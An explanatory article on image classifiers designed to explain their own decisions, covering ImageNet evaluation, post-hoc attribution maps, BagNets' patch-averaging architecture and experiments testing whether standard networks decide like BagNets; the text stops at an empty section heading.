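# BagNets and B-cos networks: image classifiers built to explain their own decisions

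## Image classifiers and the heatmaps that explain them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Since 2012 nearly all the good ones have been neural networks, which contain millions of numerical weights that training adjusts until most of the labels are right. Such a network outputs a label and a degree of confidence but no reason for its choice, and nobody can read the reason directly from the weights. BagNets (2019) and B-cos networks (2022) are two families of image classifiers whose architecture is designed to show which parts of the picture produced each decision.

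### The ImageNet task

Most of the evidence about both families comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had passed 14 million images by 2014, though researchers mainly use a smaller portion of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that defined the classification task, with 1,000 classes, more than a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and exactly one official label per photograph. The classes range from sidewinder snakes and Persian cats to barbershops and typewriter keyboards.

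Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring class is the official label. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for vision models, defines the more lenient top-5 accuracy as the share for which the official label is among the five classes with the highest confidence. The leniency makes sense because a photograph of a desk may show a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone, while the official label names only the mouse.

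The two measures can differ widely, so it matters which one a paper reports. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which compares large image encoders by training a simple classifier on top of each, one of the strongest reaches 89.2% top-1 and 98.5% top-5. Top-5 accuracy was the main measure in the competition's early years. The best entry got 71.8% in 2010 and 74.2% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet reached 83.6%, almost ten points ahead of the next team, and the 2014 winner reached 93.3%.

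The table below lists the top-1 accuracy of several image classifiers for reference. The scores for the four older networks, which often appear in work on BagNets and B-cos networks, come from *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes standard vision models with synthetic scenes. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent result for a mid-sized network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000-class training set. The top score comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which tested EVA-02, the leader on a widely used public ranking.

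| Network | Training data | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet only | 71.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet only | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 76.1% |
| ViT-5-Base | ImageNet only | 84.2% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet and much else | 91.3% |

The 84.2% is the fairer comparison for BagNets and B-cos networks, since EVA-02 was trained on far more data. The 91.3% also reflects slightly lenient scoring, because Volkov and colleagues left out test images that show none of the 1,000 classes and accepted either name where two classes mean the same thing.

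They rechecked all 50,000 images in the standard test set and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the images show objects from more than one class. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Differences of a point or so near the top of the scale are therefore hard to interpret. The larger gaps in the table are reliable enough, because the corrected labels changed the scores of conventionally trained networks by at most 1.2 points.

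### From pixels to a score

A neural network receives the image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small units. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, gives the standard form of a unit:

output = σ(w · x + b)

The unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w, sums the products, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies a non-linear function σ. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

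Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window, often 3 by 3 positions, and the layer applies the same weights wherever it places the window. One set of weights produces a grid of outputs, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern those weights match.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. After one 3-by-3 convolution, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels. After a second, it is 5 by 5, because each input to the second layer covers a 3-by-3 region. A 1-by-1 convolution doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Layers that shrink the feature maps make receptive fields grow much faster in the layers that follow. By the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million weights, every unit's receptive field covers the entire image.

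ResNet-50's last convolutional block outputs 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions each. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, leaving 2,048 numbers. For each of the 1,000 classes, a final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers, called the class's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

The last two steps are simple, and the difficulty lies in the steps before them. Brendel and Bethge (2019), who introduced BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, attribute it to the way the effect of any one part of the image on a unit depends on the state of many other parts. A ReLU unit, for example, passes on the signal from one pixel only if the sum over all its inputs is positive. A patch of striped fur can therefore raise the "tabby cat" logit in one photograph and leave it unchanged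 in another.

### Counting visual words

Before 2012, the most successful classifiers used a method that could avoid this problem, called a bag of features or a bag of visual words. The idea came from text analysis. To sort documents by topic, one can count how often each word of a chosen vocabulary occurs, leaving out words like "and" and grouping near-synonyms like "gigantic" and "enormous". The result is a long list of counts. It doesn't record the order of the words, hence the "bag", but it is often enough to identify the topic.

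For images, the program first describes many small patches using hand-designed measurements. It groups similar descriptions into clusters, and each cluster serves as a visual word. The program then counts how many of an image's patches fall into each cluster, and a classifier learns to predict the label from these counts. Brendel and Bethge put the top-5 accuracy of this approach, with refinements, at up to 75% on ImageNet, which is consistent with the 74.2% achieved by the best competition entry in 2011.

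Suppose the classifier on top is linear. Its logit for class c is then

logit = b + Σₖ wₖ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of patches that belong to visual word k and wₖ is the weight that training has given that word for class c. Since nₖ is itself a count of patches, the same sum can run over the patches one at a time, and each patch contributes exactly the weight of its word. If a spoked-wheel patch has a weight of 2 for "bicycle", then every such patch adds 2 to the logit, wherever it lies and whatever surrounds it. To explain a decision one simply marks each patch with its weight. There is nothing to estimate and nothing left over.

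That holds only for a linear classifier. With a non-linear one, the effect of one more wheel depends on all the other counts, so it can't be read separately. A linear classifier can be explained exactly because it only adds up evidence, but this also makes it crude. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, since the sum doesn't require a frame and a saddle as well.

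AlexNet's win ended this approach's time at the top of the rankings. Accuracy went up steeply, and the patch-by-patch account went away.

### Attribution maps

The account matters because accuracy alone doesn't show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin, one labelled "sunscreen" and the other probably showing body paint. The cream looks much the same in both, and only the surroundings (a beach, a festival) suggest which is which. They also gave networks tight crops around the largest labelled object instead of whole photographs, and EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar framing, since the network learned from whole photographs, but some very likely comes from the missing background.

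An attribution map is a heatmap meant to explain a classifier's decision on a single image. It assigns each pixel or region a share of the model's score for a class. If the map for a photo of a bottle on a beach highlights the beach and not the bottle, a developer learns that the model may be relying on the background, which an accuracy figure would not reveal.

Most attribution maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method computes them for an ordinary network after training. Researchers usually compare BagNets and B-cos networks with four such methods. In the formulas, which follow Fel, x is the image, f(x) is the logit, and the gradient ∇f(x) gives how fast the logit changes with each pixel value.

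- The gradient, ∇f(x), rates each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would move the logit.
- Input×Gradient, x ⊙ ∇f(x), multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients, (x − x₀) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x₀, usually all zeros, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
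- Grad-CAM, max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ), adds up the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Each formula defines a pixel's importance differently, and the formulas can give quite different maps for the same network and image. There is no known correct map to check them against. People tend to judge a map by whether it looks sensible, but it can look sensible for reasons that have little to do with the network.

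Grad-CAM's heatmaps for ResNet-50 are smooth and usually line up with the object. The smoothness comes from interpolating a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. The placement may also mislead, because each cell's receptive field covers the entire image. Heat over a dog's head means that the units at that position contributed to the logit, but those units may have responded to pixels elsewhere in the image. Brendel and Bethge raise this objection against class activation maps, the method Grad-CAM is derived from.

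Gradient maps have the opposite problem. They follow directly from the network's computation but look like noise. A popular remedy is to make many copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the resulting gradients. The average is easier to read, but it describes how the network behaves on the altered images rather than on the original. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) note more generally that making an explanation look better may make it less faithful to the model.

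Input×Gradient leaves out bias terms, so the contributions it assigns to the inputs may not add up to the output. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 3) outputs 1 when x = 2. The gradient is 2, so Input×Gradient assigns the input a contribution of 4. The difference is the bias term, −3. A large network has thousands of bias terms, and the heatmap doesn't show their combined effect on a logit.

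When Fel and his colleagues tested attribution methods with human users, the maps helped users spot a bias in simple cases but were of little use in complicated ones. One possible cause Fel considers is that the networks rely on strategies too unlike human ones. Another is that the maps show where the important pixels are but not what the network has detected there. This second concern applies to any heatmap, even a perfectly accurate one.

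### Building the explanation in

Instead of improving post-hoc methods, researchers can design a network whose own computation provides the explanation. Such an explanation is called model-inherent. The patch weights of a linear bag-of-words classifier are an example. Because the heatmap doesn't come from a separate method, the question of whether it represents the model accurately does not arise in the same form as it does for post-hoc methods.

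But the explanation applies only to the redesigned network. A hospital already using an ordinary ResNet-50 would have to train and approve a replacement to get such explanations, and the constraint that makes the replacement's computation readable may also make it less accurate. Brendel and Bethge think the trade-off is worthwhile for many uses, and compare it to the common practice of fitting a linear model where a more complicated one would do somewhat better.

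An explanation can be exact and still be unreadable. Böhle and colleagues point out that for any given image an ordinary ReLU network, bias terms aside, already amounts to a weighted sum of the pixels, but the weights make no sense to a human reader. A useful design has to give an explanation that is both true to the computation and understandable. BagNets do this by limiting each feature to one small patch of the image and averaging over patches to get the logit. B-cos networks leave the whole image available but restrict how each unit computes. The network still amounts to a weighted sum of the pixels, but training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns in the image.

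## BagNets: averaging evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge built BagNets by reducing the area of the image that can influence each unit in ResNet-50. A BagNet works much like the old linear bag-of-visual-words classifier, except that a trained network replaces the hand-designed measurements. It classifies an image in four steps.

1. The network turns every patch of q by q pixels into a feature vector, a list of 2,048 numbers.
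2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns each feature vector into 1,000 logits, one per class.
3. For each class, the model averages the logits over all patches.
4. The softmax function converts the 1,000 averages into probabilities.

The patch size q is 9, 17 or 33 pixels, which gives BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33. A 33-by-33 patch covers about 2% of the usual 224-by-224 input, and a 9-by-9 patch covers less than 0.2%. The model has no vocabulary of visual words. Brendel and Bethge note that one could be added, but they saw no benefit for interpretability.

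Brendel explains in the notes to the released code that the user feeds in the whole image, as with any other network, and the small receptive fields have the same effect as cutting it into patches. Training uses a standard ImageNet script with default settings and only whole-image labels.

### Keeping the receptive field small

ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks in four stages. Each block applies a 1-by-1, a 3-by-3 and another 1-by-1 convolution, then adds the block's input to the result through a shortcut connection. Only the 3-by-3 convolution enlarges the receptive field. BagNet-33 keeps it in the first block of each stage and replaces it with a 1-by-1 convolution in the other twelve blocks. At the start of the network, a 1-by-1 and a 3-by-3 convolution replace ResNet-50's 7-by-7 convolution and the pooling step after it, according to *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal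 Myopathy* (2025), which pairs BagNet-33 with ResNet-50 to read muscle scans.

The size of the receptive field also depends on strides. A layer's stride is the number of positions its window moves at each step, so a stride of 2 halves the width of the feature map. Let K be the receptive field so far and S the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring units. A layer with window size k and stride s changes them as follows:

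K_new = K + (k − 1) × S

S_new = S × s

A single pixel has K = 1 and S = 1. For BagNet-33, with the strides of the released code, the 3-by-3 convolutions give:

| 3-by-3 convolution | Stride | Receptive field | Spacing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the network | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Stage 1 | 2 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 2 |
| Stage 2 | 2 | 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 | 4 |
| Stage 3 | 2 | 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 | 8 |
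| Stage 4 | 1 | 17 + 2 × 8 = 33 | 8 |

BagNet-17 drops the 3-by-3 convolution in stage 4, and BagNet-9 drops those in stages 3 and 4. If all sixteen blocks keep a 3-by-3 convolution, the same arithmetic gives a receptive field of 177 pixels. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of tiny objects in large images, compares adapted BagNets with receptive fields of 9, 33 and 177 pixels.

Many networks surround each feature map with a border of zeros, called padding, so that 3-by-3 convolutions don't shrink it. The original BagNets have no padding. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) points out that each final unit corresponds exactly to a square of the input image only if the network has no padding. With padding, units near the edge receive some zeros instead of image pixels, and the network can use these zeros to locate the edge. For a 224-pixel image,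 the unpadded BagNet-33 produces a final grid of 24 by 24 units, one for each of 576 overlapping patches.

Without padding, the feature maps shrink, and the original code has to crop the shortcut connections to fit. berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated and retrained version of the models, restores the padding to avoid this cropping and to reduce artifacts in the heatmaps of retinal photographs, where the eye is surrounded by black.

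A small receptive field also requires that no other operation carry information between distant positions. ResNet-50's batch normalisation meets this requirement at test time because it rescales feature maps using constants stored during training. *Needles in Haystacks* instead uses instance normalisation, which rescales each map using statistics computed over the whole image being classified, so the evidence from each patch depends slightly on pixels outside it.

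### From patch logits to a decision

Write h_p for the feature vector of patch p, P for the number of patches, and w_c and b_c for the linear classifier's weights and bias for class c. The patch's logit is

ℓ_c(p) = w_c · h_p + b_c

and the logit for the whole image is the average, (1/P) Σ_p ℓ_c(p).

ResNet-50 performs these steps in the opposite order: it averages the feature vectors first and applies the classifier once. The order makes no difference, because

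w_c · ((1/P) Σ_p h_p) + b_c = (1/P) Σ_p (w_c · h_p + b_c)

A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, and the average of P copies of b_c is just b_c. So a BagNet can keep ResNet-50's final layers and still produce a separate logit for every patch. A ReLU layer between the averaging and the class scores would break this equality. The equality also holds for ResNet-50, but there each h_p depends on the entire image, so ℓ_c(p) doesn't measure the evidence in any one patch.

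Each patch contributes ℓ_c(p)/P, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. Researchers call this property completeness.

For a small example, take an image made of four separate patches and a model with two classes, "tabby cat" and "red fox".

| Patch | Tabby cat logit | Red fox logit |
|---|---|---|
| Striped fur | 6 | 1 |
| Eye | 4 | 2 |
| Ear | 3 | 4 |
| Carpet | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

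Softmax turns the averages into a probability of 73% for the cat. If the striped fur is covered with a grey square that scores 0 for both classes, the cat's logit falls by the fur's contribution, 6/4, to 1.5. The fox's logit falls to 7/4 = 1.75, so the model now predicts fox. Covering only the eye would lower the cat's logit by 4/4 = 1, and covering both patches lowers it by 2.5, the sum of the two contributions. Swapping the patches around doesn't change the logits.

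Interpreting a patch's evidence requires comparing its logits across classes. The ear patch has a positive cat logit, so a heatmap for "tabby cat" would show it as evidence for the cat, even though its fox logit is higher. Adding the same amount to a patch's logits for all classes would change the heatmaps but not the probabilities.

A grey square has logits of its own, so covering a patch with one changes the total by the difference between the old and new scores, divided by P. Patches also overlap, so one change to the image can affect many of them. Brendel and Bethge note that the effects of several changes still add up exactly when the changes lie more than q pixels apart, because no patch then contains two of them. Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them alters a BagNet's output somewhat, because it creates new patches across the seams.

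### Accuracy and speed

On ImageNet, Brendel and Bethge report a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, both well above the best systems with hand-designed features. They describe the 17-pixel result as on par with AlexNet. This is fair for a single AlexNet, but its higher score in the 2012 competition came from averaging several networks.

The retrained models from berenslab provide both measures for all three patch sizes:

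| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 65.5% | 86.3% |

BagNet-33 classifies about two in three images correctly, even though it combines information across more than 33 pixels only by averaging. Its accuracy is roughly ten points below ResNet-50's, but the small patches may not account for the whole gap. Replacing twelve 3-by-3 convolutions also removes about 7 million of ResNet-50's 25 million weights. *Needles in Haystacks* widened the affected layers by a factor of 2.5 to make up for such a loss, but the original BagNets have no such widening. Their accuracy is therefore best read as a lower bound on what patches of each size can achieve.

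Published accuracy figures for the original BagNet-33 can differ by a couple of points because the model is sensitive to numerical precision. berenslab measured 66.7% top-1 accuracy with standard 32-bit arithmetic, 64.2% with TF32, a faster and less precise number format that recent graphics chips support, and 58.0% with a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The original model contains "dead" layers whose weights are almost zero. Setting these weights to exactly zero leaves the output unchanged, but in the less precise formats they introduce rounding noise that spreads through the network. The retrained model scores 65.5% in all three formats.

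BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50. In Brendel and Bethge's test, they processed about 155 images per second regardless of patch size, while ResNet-50 processed 570. BagNets are slower because they shrink their feature maps less. BagNet-33's last stage computes features at 576 positions, compared with 49 for ResNet-50.

### Counting patches instead of weighing them

A BagNet could in principle base its decisions on a few patches with very large logits. To test how much the exact values matter in BagNet-33, Brendel and Bethge thresholded the patch logits in two ways. The first raised every value below the threshold to the threshold and left the rest unchanged. The second set values below the threshold to 0 and values above it to 1. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy with the second method stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the normal model's.

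When each patch's evidence for a class is reduced to whether it passes a threshold, the class's score is the share of patches that pass. BagNet-33 loses little accuracy when it only counts patches in this way, as older visual-word models did. The size of the highlighted area in a heatmap can therefore matter more than how intense the colour is at its brightest point.

Self-supervised learning provides further evidence that small patches carry most of the information needed to classify ImageNet images. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images, for example by producing similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, replaced the usual crops of varying size with patches of one fixed size. They averaged the feature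 vectors of an image's patches and trained a linear classifier on the averages, so the same algebra applies as in a BagNet. Top-1 accuracy with 32-by-32 patches was 62%, not far below BagNet-33's, although the network had learned its features without labels.

A patch-based model that averaged 16 patches per image did better, at 67.9%, but the same training method with crops of varying size reached 73.2%. Chen and colleagues didn't tune the settings for patches, and they suspect this explains the difference. They may be right, but another of their results suggests that averaging loses useful information. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, they averaged features within regions of each image and joined the regional averages into one vector, which preserves the rough layout. This tended to work clearly better than averaging over the whole image.

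### What the patches revealed

Because each patch has its own logits, Brendel and Bethge could run the models over all the validation images and find the patches with the highest logit for a given class. They did this separately for images that belong to the class and images that don't. Top patches from images in the class show which features the model has learned to associate with it, while those from other images show which features are likely to cause errors.

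The best-known case is the tench, a large freshwater fish. Many of the patches that give the strongest evidence for this class show human fingers against a greenish background. The photographs labelled "tench" feature people holding the fish up as a trophy, so fingers predict the label. The model has learned a regularity in the photographs that has nothing to do with the fish's anatomy, and testing accuracy on similar photographs would never reveal this.

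Other classes have less surprising cues that are still easy to confuse:

- For "book jacket" the main evidence is the text on the cover, and text on T-shirts and websites also scores highly.
- Typewriter keys often count as evidence for a handheld computer.
- The models recognise flamingos by their beaks, which leads to confusion with storks and other birds.
- For "groom" the strongest cue is the place where a suit meets a neck. Plenty of men who aren't getting married have one.

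The same method can explain individual mistakes. BagNet-33 classified one photograph labelled "cleaver" as "granny smith", a green apple. The three most influential patches show the edges of cucumber slices, which look like apple peel at that scale. BagNet-33 also misclassified a miniskirt as a book jacket because of prominent lettering, and parts of a thimble as a gas mask. VGG-16, an ordinary network, misclassified these images too.

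Brendel and Bethge also show heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test images. Most of the evidence lies on or around the objects, such as the eyes and legs of animals and the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin, and the model largely ignores the forest behind a deer. Ten images are too few to conclude that BagNets generally ignore backgrounds, and the tench patches show that they sometimes don't. The highest-scoring patches for a class are also extreme cases, because they were selected for their scores. A typical decision probably depends on many less striking patches, since BagNet-33 still works when it only counts patches.

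### What a patch heatmap leaves open

The sum over patches is exact, but the model doesn't define how to divide a patch's logit among its pixels, of which a 33-by-33 patch has 1,089. Neighbouring patches in BagNet-33 start 8 pixels apart and share about three quarters of their area, and a pixel well inside the image lies in at least 16 patches. One small detail, such as an eye, can therefore raise the logits of a cluster of patches. If the heatmap places each patch's score at the patch's centre, the detail appears as a blob that extends up to 16 pixels beyond it in every direction.

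Smaller patches reduce the blur but also the accuracy, and the maps may still be hard to understand. *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) applied BagNets to brain scans and found that smaller receptive fields gave more localised predictions, as on ImageNet, but the maps seemed less interpretable than those for everyday photographs. A reader can recognise a beak in a small patch much more easily than a sign of ageing in a patch of brain tissue.

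A BagNet does not explain how it evaluates each patch, because it does this with a deep network of ReLU units that is as opaque as any other. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" to mean only the way the model combines evidence from patches into a decision. A person looking at the tench patches notices fingers, but the network may be responding to the fingers, to skin colour next to green, or to a row of parallel edges. Finding out would require altering the patches and running the model again.

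Training adds a further uncertainty because it compares only the averaged logits with the correct label. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) objects that this leaves it unclear which label the network assigns to a single patch. It instead proposes training standard networks to classify every patch as the class of the image it came from, so that each patch logit is itself a prediction. However, a patch of empty sky must then count as an example of "airliner", whereas a BagNet can give that patch a low score and rely on the wings.

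Averaging suits some tasks badly. With 576 patches, each patch changes a logit by only 1/576 of its own score, so a small object that should decide the class can have too little effect. This is rarely a problem on ImageNet, where objects tend to fill much of the frame, but it may be for a medical scan with one tiny lesion. *Needles in Haystacks* compared averaging with other ways of combining positions on the task of deciding whether a large canvas of scattered digits contained a 3. When the 3 occupied a very small share of the canvas, taking the maximum over positions located it best. But the result is then no longer a sum over patches, because each feature comes from whichever position has the highest value. Removing one patch can therefore bring in another that previously contributed nothing.

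## Do standard networks decide the same way?

BagNets classify most ImageNet photographs correctly from small patches. Brendel and Bethge drew a broader conclusion from this about the ordinary networks of the time, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They suggested that these networks beat the old visual-word models mostly through better fine-tuning, and that their way of deciding was not fundamentally different. The argument runs:

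1. Evidence from small patches, added up without regard to position, is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet.
2. Ordinary networks behave like BagNets.
3. So ordinary networks also rely largely on adding up local evidence.

The accuracy of BagNets supports only the first step, because it shows what is sufficient for the task but not what other networks use. Many people can identify a song from its lyrics alone, but that doesn't mean listeners ignore the tune.

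The sufficiency of local evidence does make it more plausible that standard networks rely on it too. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so if local evidence produces them, there is little pressure to learn how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge made five comparisons to test whether standard networks learn this anyway.

### Correlated logits

The simplest comparison was between the logits of VGG-16 and those of each BagNet. Their Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship, was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33.

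These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. Any two good classifiers give a photograph of a tabby a high logit for "tabby cat" and a low one for "fire engine", so their logits would correlate even if one relied on fur and the other on outlines. The correlation also rises with the BagNet's accuracy, as we would expect if it came from both models getting the same images right. It would help to know how strongly VGG-16's logits correlate with those of another ordinary network. Brendel and Bethge call their figures only a first hint, because the figures don't show how either model reached its decision.

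### Scrambled images

If VGG-16 works like a BagNet, it should still recognise an image whose parts have moved. Cutting up a photograph and shuffling the tiles creates artificial seams, so Brendel and Bethge used a texture synthesis algorithm instead. It adjusts an image until certain statistics of a network's feature maps match those of the original photograph. If F_ik is the value of feature map i at position k, the statistics for one layer are

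G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Each entry of this table, called a Gram matrix, measures how strongly two features occur together. The entries are summed over all positions, so the matrix doesn't record where anything was. The resulting "texturised" image has much the same local features as the photograph, but their layout is jumbled.

VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the originals to 79.4% on the texturised versions. These are presumably top-5 figures, since its top-1 accuracy is 71.6%. Brendel and Bethge say that people find the texturised images much harder, but give no human score.

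The small drop is evidence that layout matters little to VGG-16, because its final layers receive the feature maps position by position and could have learned to depend on the layout. But the features that survive the scrambling may be large. By the receptive-field formula used above for BagNets, a unit at the end of VGG-16's fourth group of convolutions covers 92 by 92 pixels, and one at the end of the fifth covers 196 by 196. If the algorithm matches layers this deep, a texturised image may keep a whole head or wheel intact.

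The contrast with human viewers is weaker evidence, because the algorithm tailors its images to a network's features and not to human vision. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. When they matched the latest stages of ten vision networks, the networks still recognised the images, but people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. This procedure does not sum the activations over positions before matching them, so a gap between network and human recognition can appear without deliberate scrambling.

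*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed the result for late layers of single networks, but found that images optimised for several networks at once can look natural. Much of what makes the images unrecognisable therefore seems specific to the network they were optimised for. A stricter scrambling test would run the texturised images through a network that wasn't used to make them.

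ResNets and DenseNets have no comparable result, because the algorithm doesn't work well with their features. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) traced the problem in ResNets to shortcut connections, which let a few activations grow from layer to layer until they dominate the Gram matrices. The algorithm then reproduces those few patterns and neglects the rest. Removing the shortcuts largely solved the problem, and a VGG-like network developed it when shortcuts were added. Brendel and Bethge had thought the cause might instead be stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

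The same failure occurred in networks with random weights, which have not learned to classify anything, so we can infer little from it about how a trained ResNet combines evidence. Wang and his coauthors also made the Gram matrices usable for ResNets by smoothing the activations first, so the missing test now looks feasible.

### Masking patches together and separately

In a BagNet-q, the effects of changes more than q pixels apart add up exactly. If ℓ(x) is the logit for image x, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are such changes, then

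ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

The left side is the drop in the logit when all the changes happen together, and the right side is the sum of the drops when each change happens alone.

An ordinary network need not satisfy this equation. Suppose a network adds 4 to the "tabby cat" logit if at least one eye is visible. Covering either eye alone leaves the logit unchanged, but covering both lowers it by 4. The separate effects add up to 0, so the two sides of the equation are not equal.

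Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. The masks were always one square's width apart and covered about a quarter of the image. They measured the drop with all the masks and with each mask alone, then computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation. They repeated this for different square sizes and networks. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

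This is the most direct of the five comparisons, because it tests how a network combines evidence rather than what it outputs. But a high correlation doesn't show that the equation holds. If the effect of masking everything together were always exactly half the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would be 1 even though the effects were far from additive.

The number of masks also falls as their size grows, from 196 for 8-pixel squares on a 224-pixel image to only four for 56-pixel squares. Fewer masks have fewer chances to interact, and with a single mask the two sides are identical by definition. This may partly explain why interactions appear to fade with distance, but it can't explain the differences between networks, which were all tested with the same masks.

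Those differences have another possible cause, which is that some networks cope badly with masks of any kind. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blanked out half of each image in randomly chosen 16-by-16 patches. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, still reached 70%. (A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets all of them exchange information in every layer.)

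The weakness isn't common to all convolutional networks, either. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, ran a similar test on 5,000 ImageNet images. With 30% of the patches blanked, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 17.9%, but that of ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, only fell from 97.2% to 90.0%. Brendel and Bethge used average colours instead of blanks, which may do less damage. Still, an image with a quarter of its area masked is unlike anything in the training set, so some of ResNet-50's interactions may come from the masks disrupting the network.

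Even genuine interactions wouldn't show that a network uses the arrangement of parts. A non-linear classifier on top of visual-word counts also violates the equation, although the counts contain no information about layout. The result for deeper networks suggests that they don't simply add up local evidence, but it doesn't establish whether they take positions into account.

### Errors on the same classes

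Brendel and Bethge also plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy on each ImageNet class against that of ordinary networks, and included a plot of VGG-11 against VGG-16 for reference. The models tended to do well and badly on the same classes.

That would probably happen with almost any pair of models. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different models, including BagNet-33, a vision transformer and a network trained on pairs of images and text. At least ten of the eleven models were right on 46.0% of the test images, and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%. Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal differences between the models.

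Whole classes differ in difficulty too. For a standard ResNet-18, earthstars (a kind of fungus) and freight cars were among the easiest classes, and spatulas and velvet were among the hardest. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong, agreement between many pairs of models fell close to the level expected if their errors were independent.

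A finer comparison looks at individual images and corrects for chance. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of images even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency is defined as

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured it for sixteen standard networks and found that they agreed with each other more than people did.

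Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, whose coauthors include Brendel and Bethge, applied the measure to a BagNet. They compared ResNet-50's errors with those of three other models on five sets of altered images:

| Images | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT-S) | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
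| Photographs in a painting's style | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Edges only | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| One object's shape with another's texture | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

ResNet-50's errors resemble a vision transformer's more than they resemble BagNet-9's in all five sets, although the gap is small in the last. Geirhos and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that flexible networks trained on the same photographs find the same shortcuts and that a tightly constrained model can't use all of them. If so, ResNet-50 has learned regularities that don't fit into 9-pixel patches.

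The table is weaker evidence against the 2019 argument than it may seem. BagNet-9 is the least accurate BagNet, and a large difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. BagNet-33, which is more accurate, might well have come closer. The altered images also remove or change much of the local detail that BagNets depend on, which makes similarity harder to detect.

### Masking what a BagNet highlights

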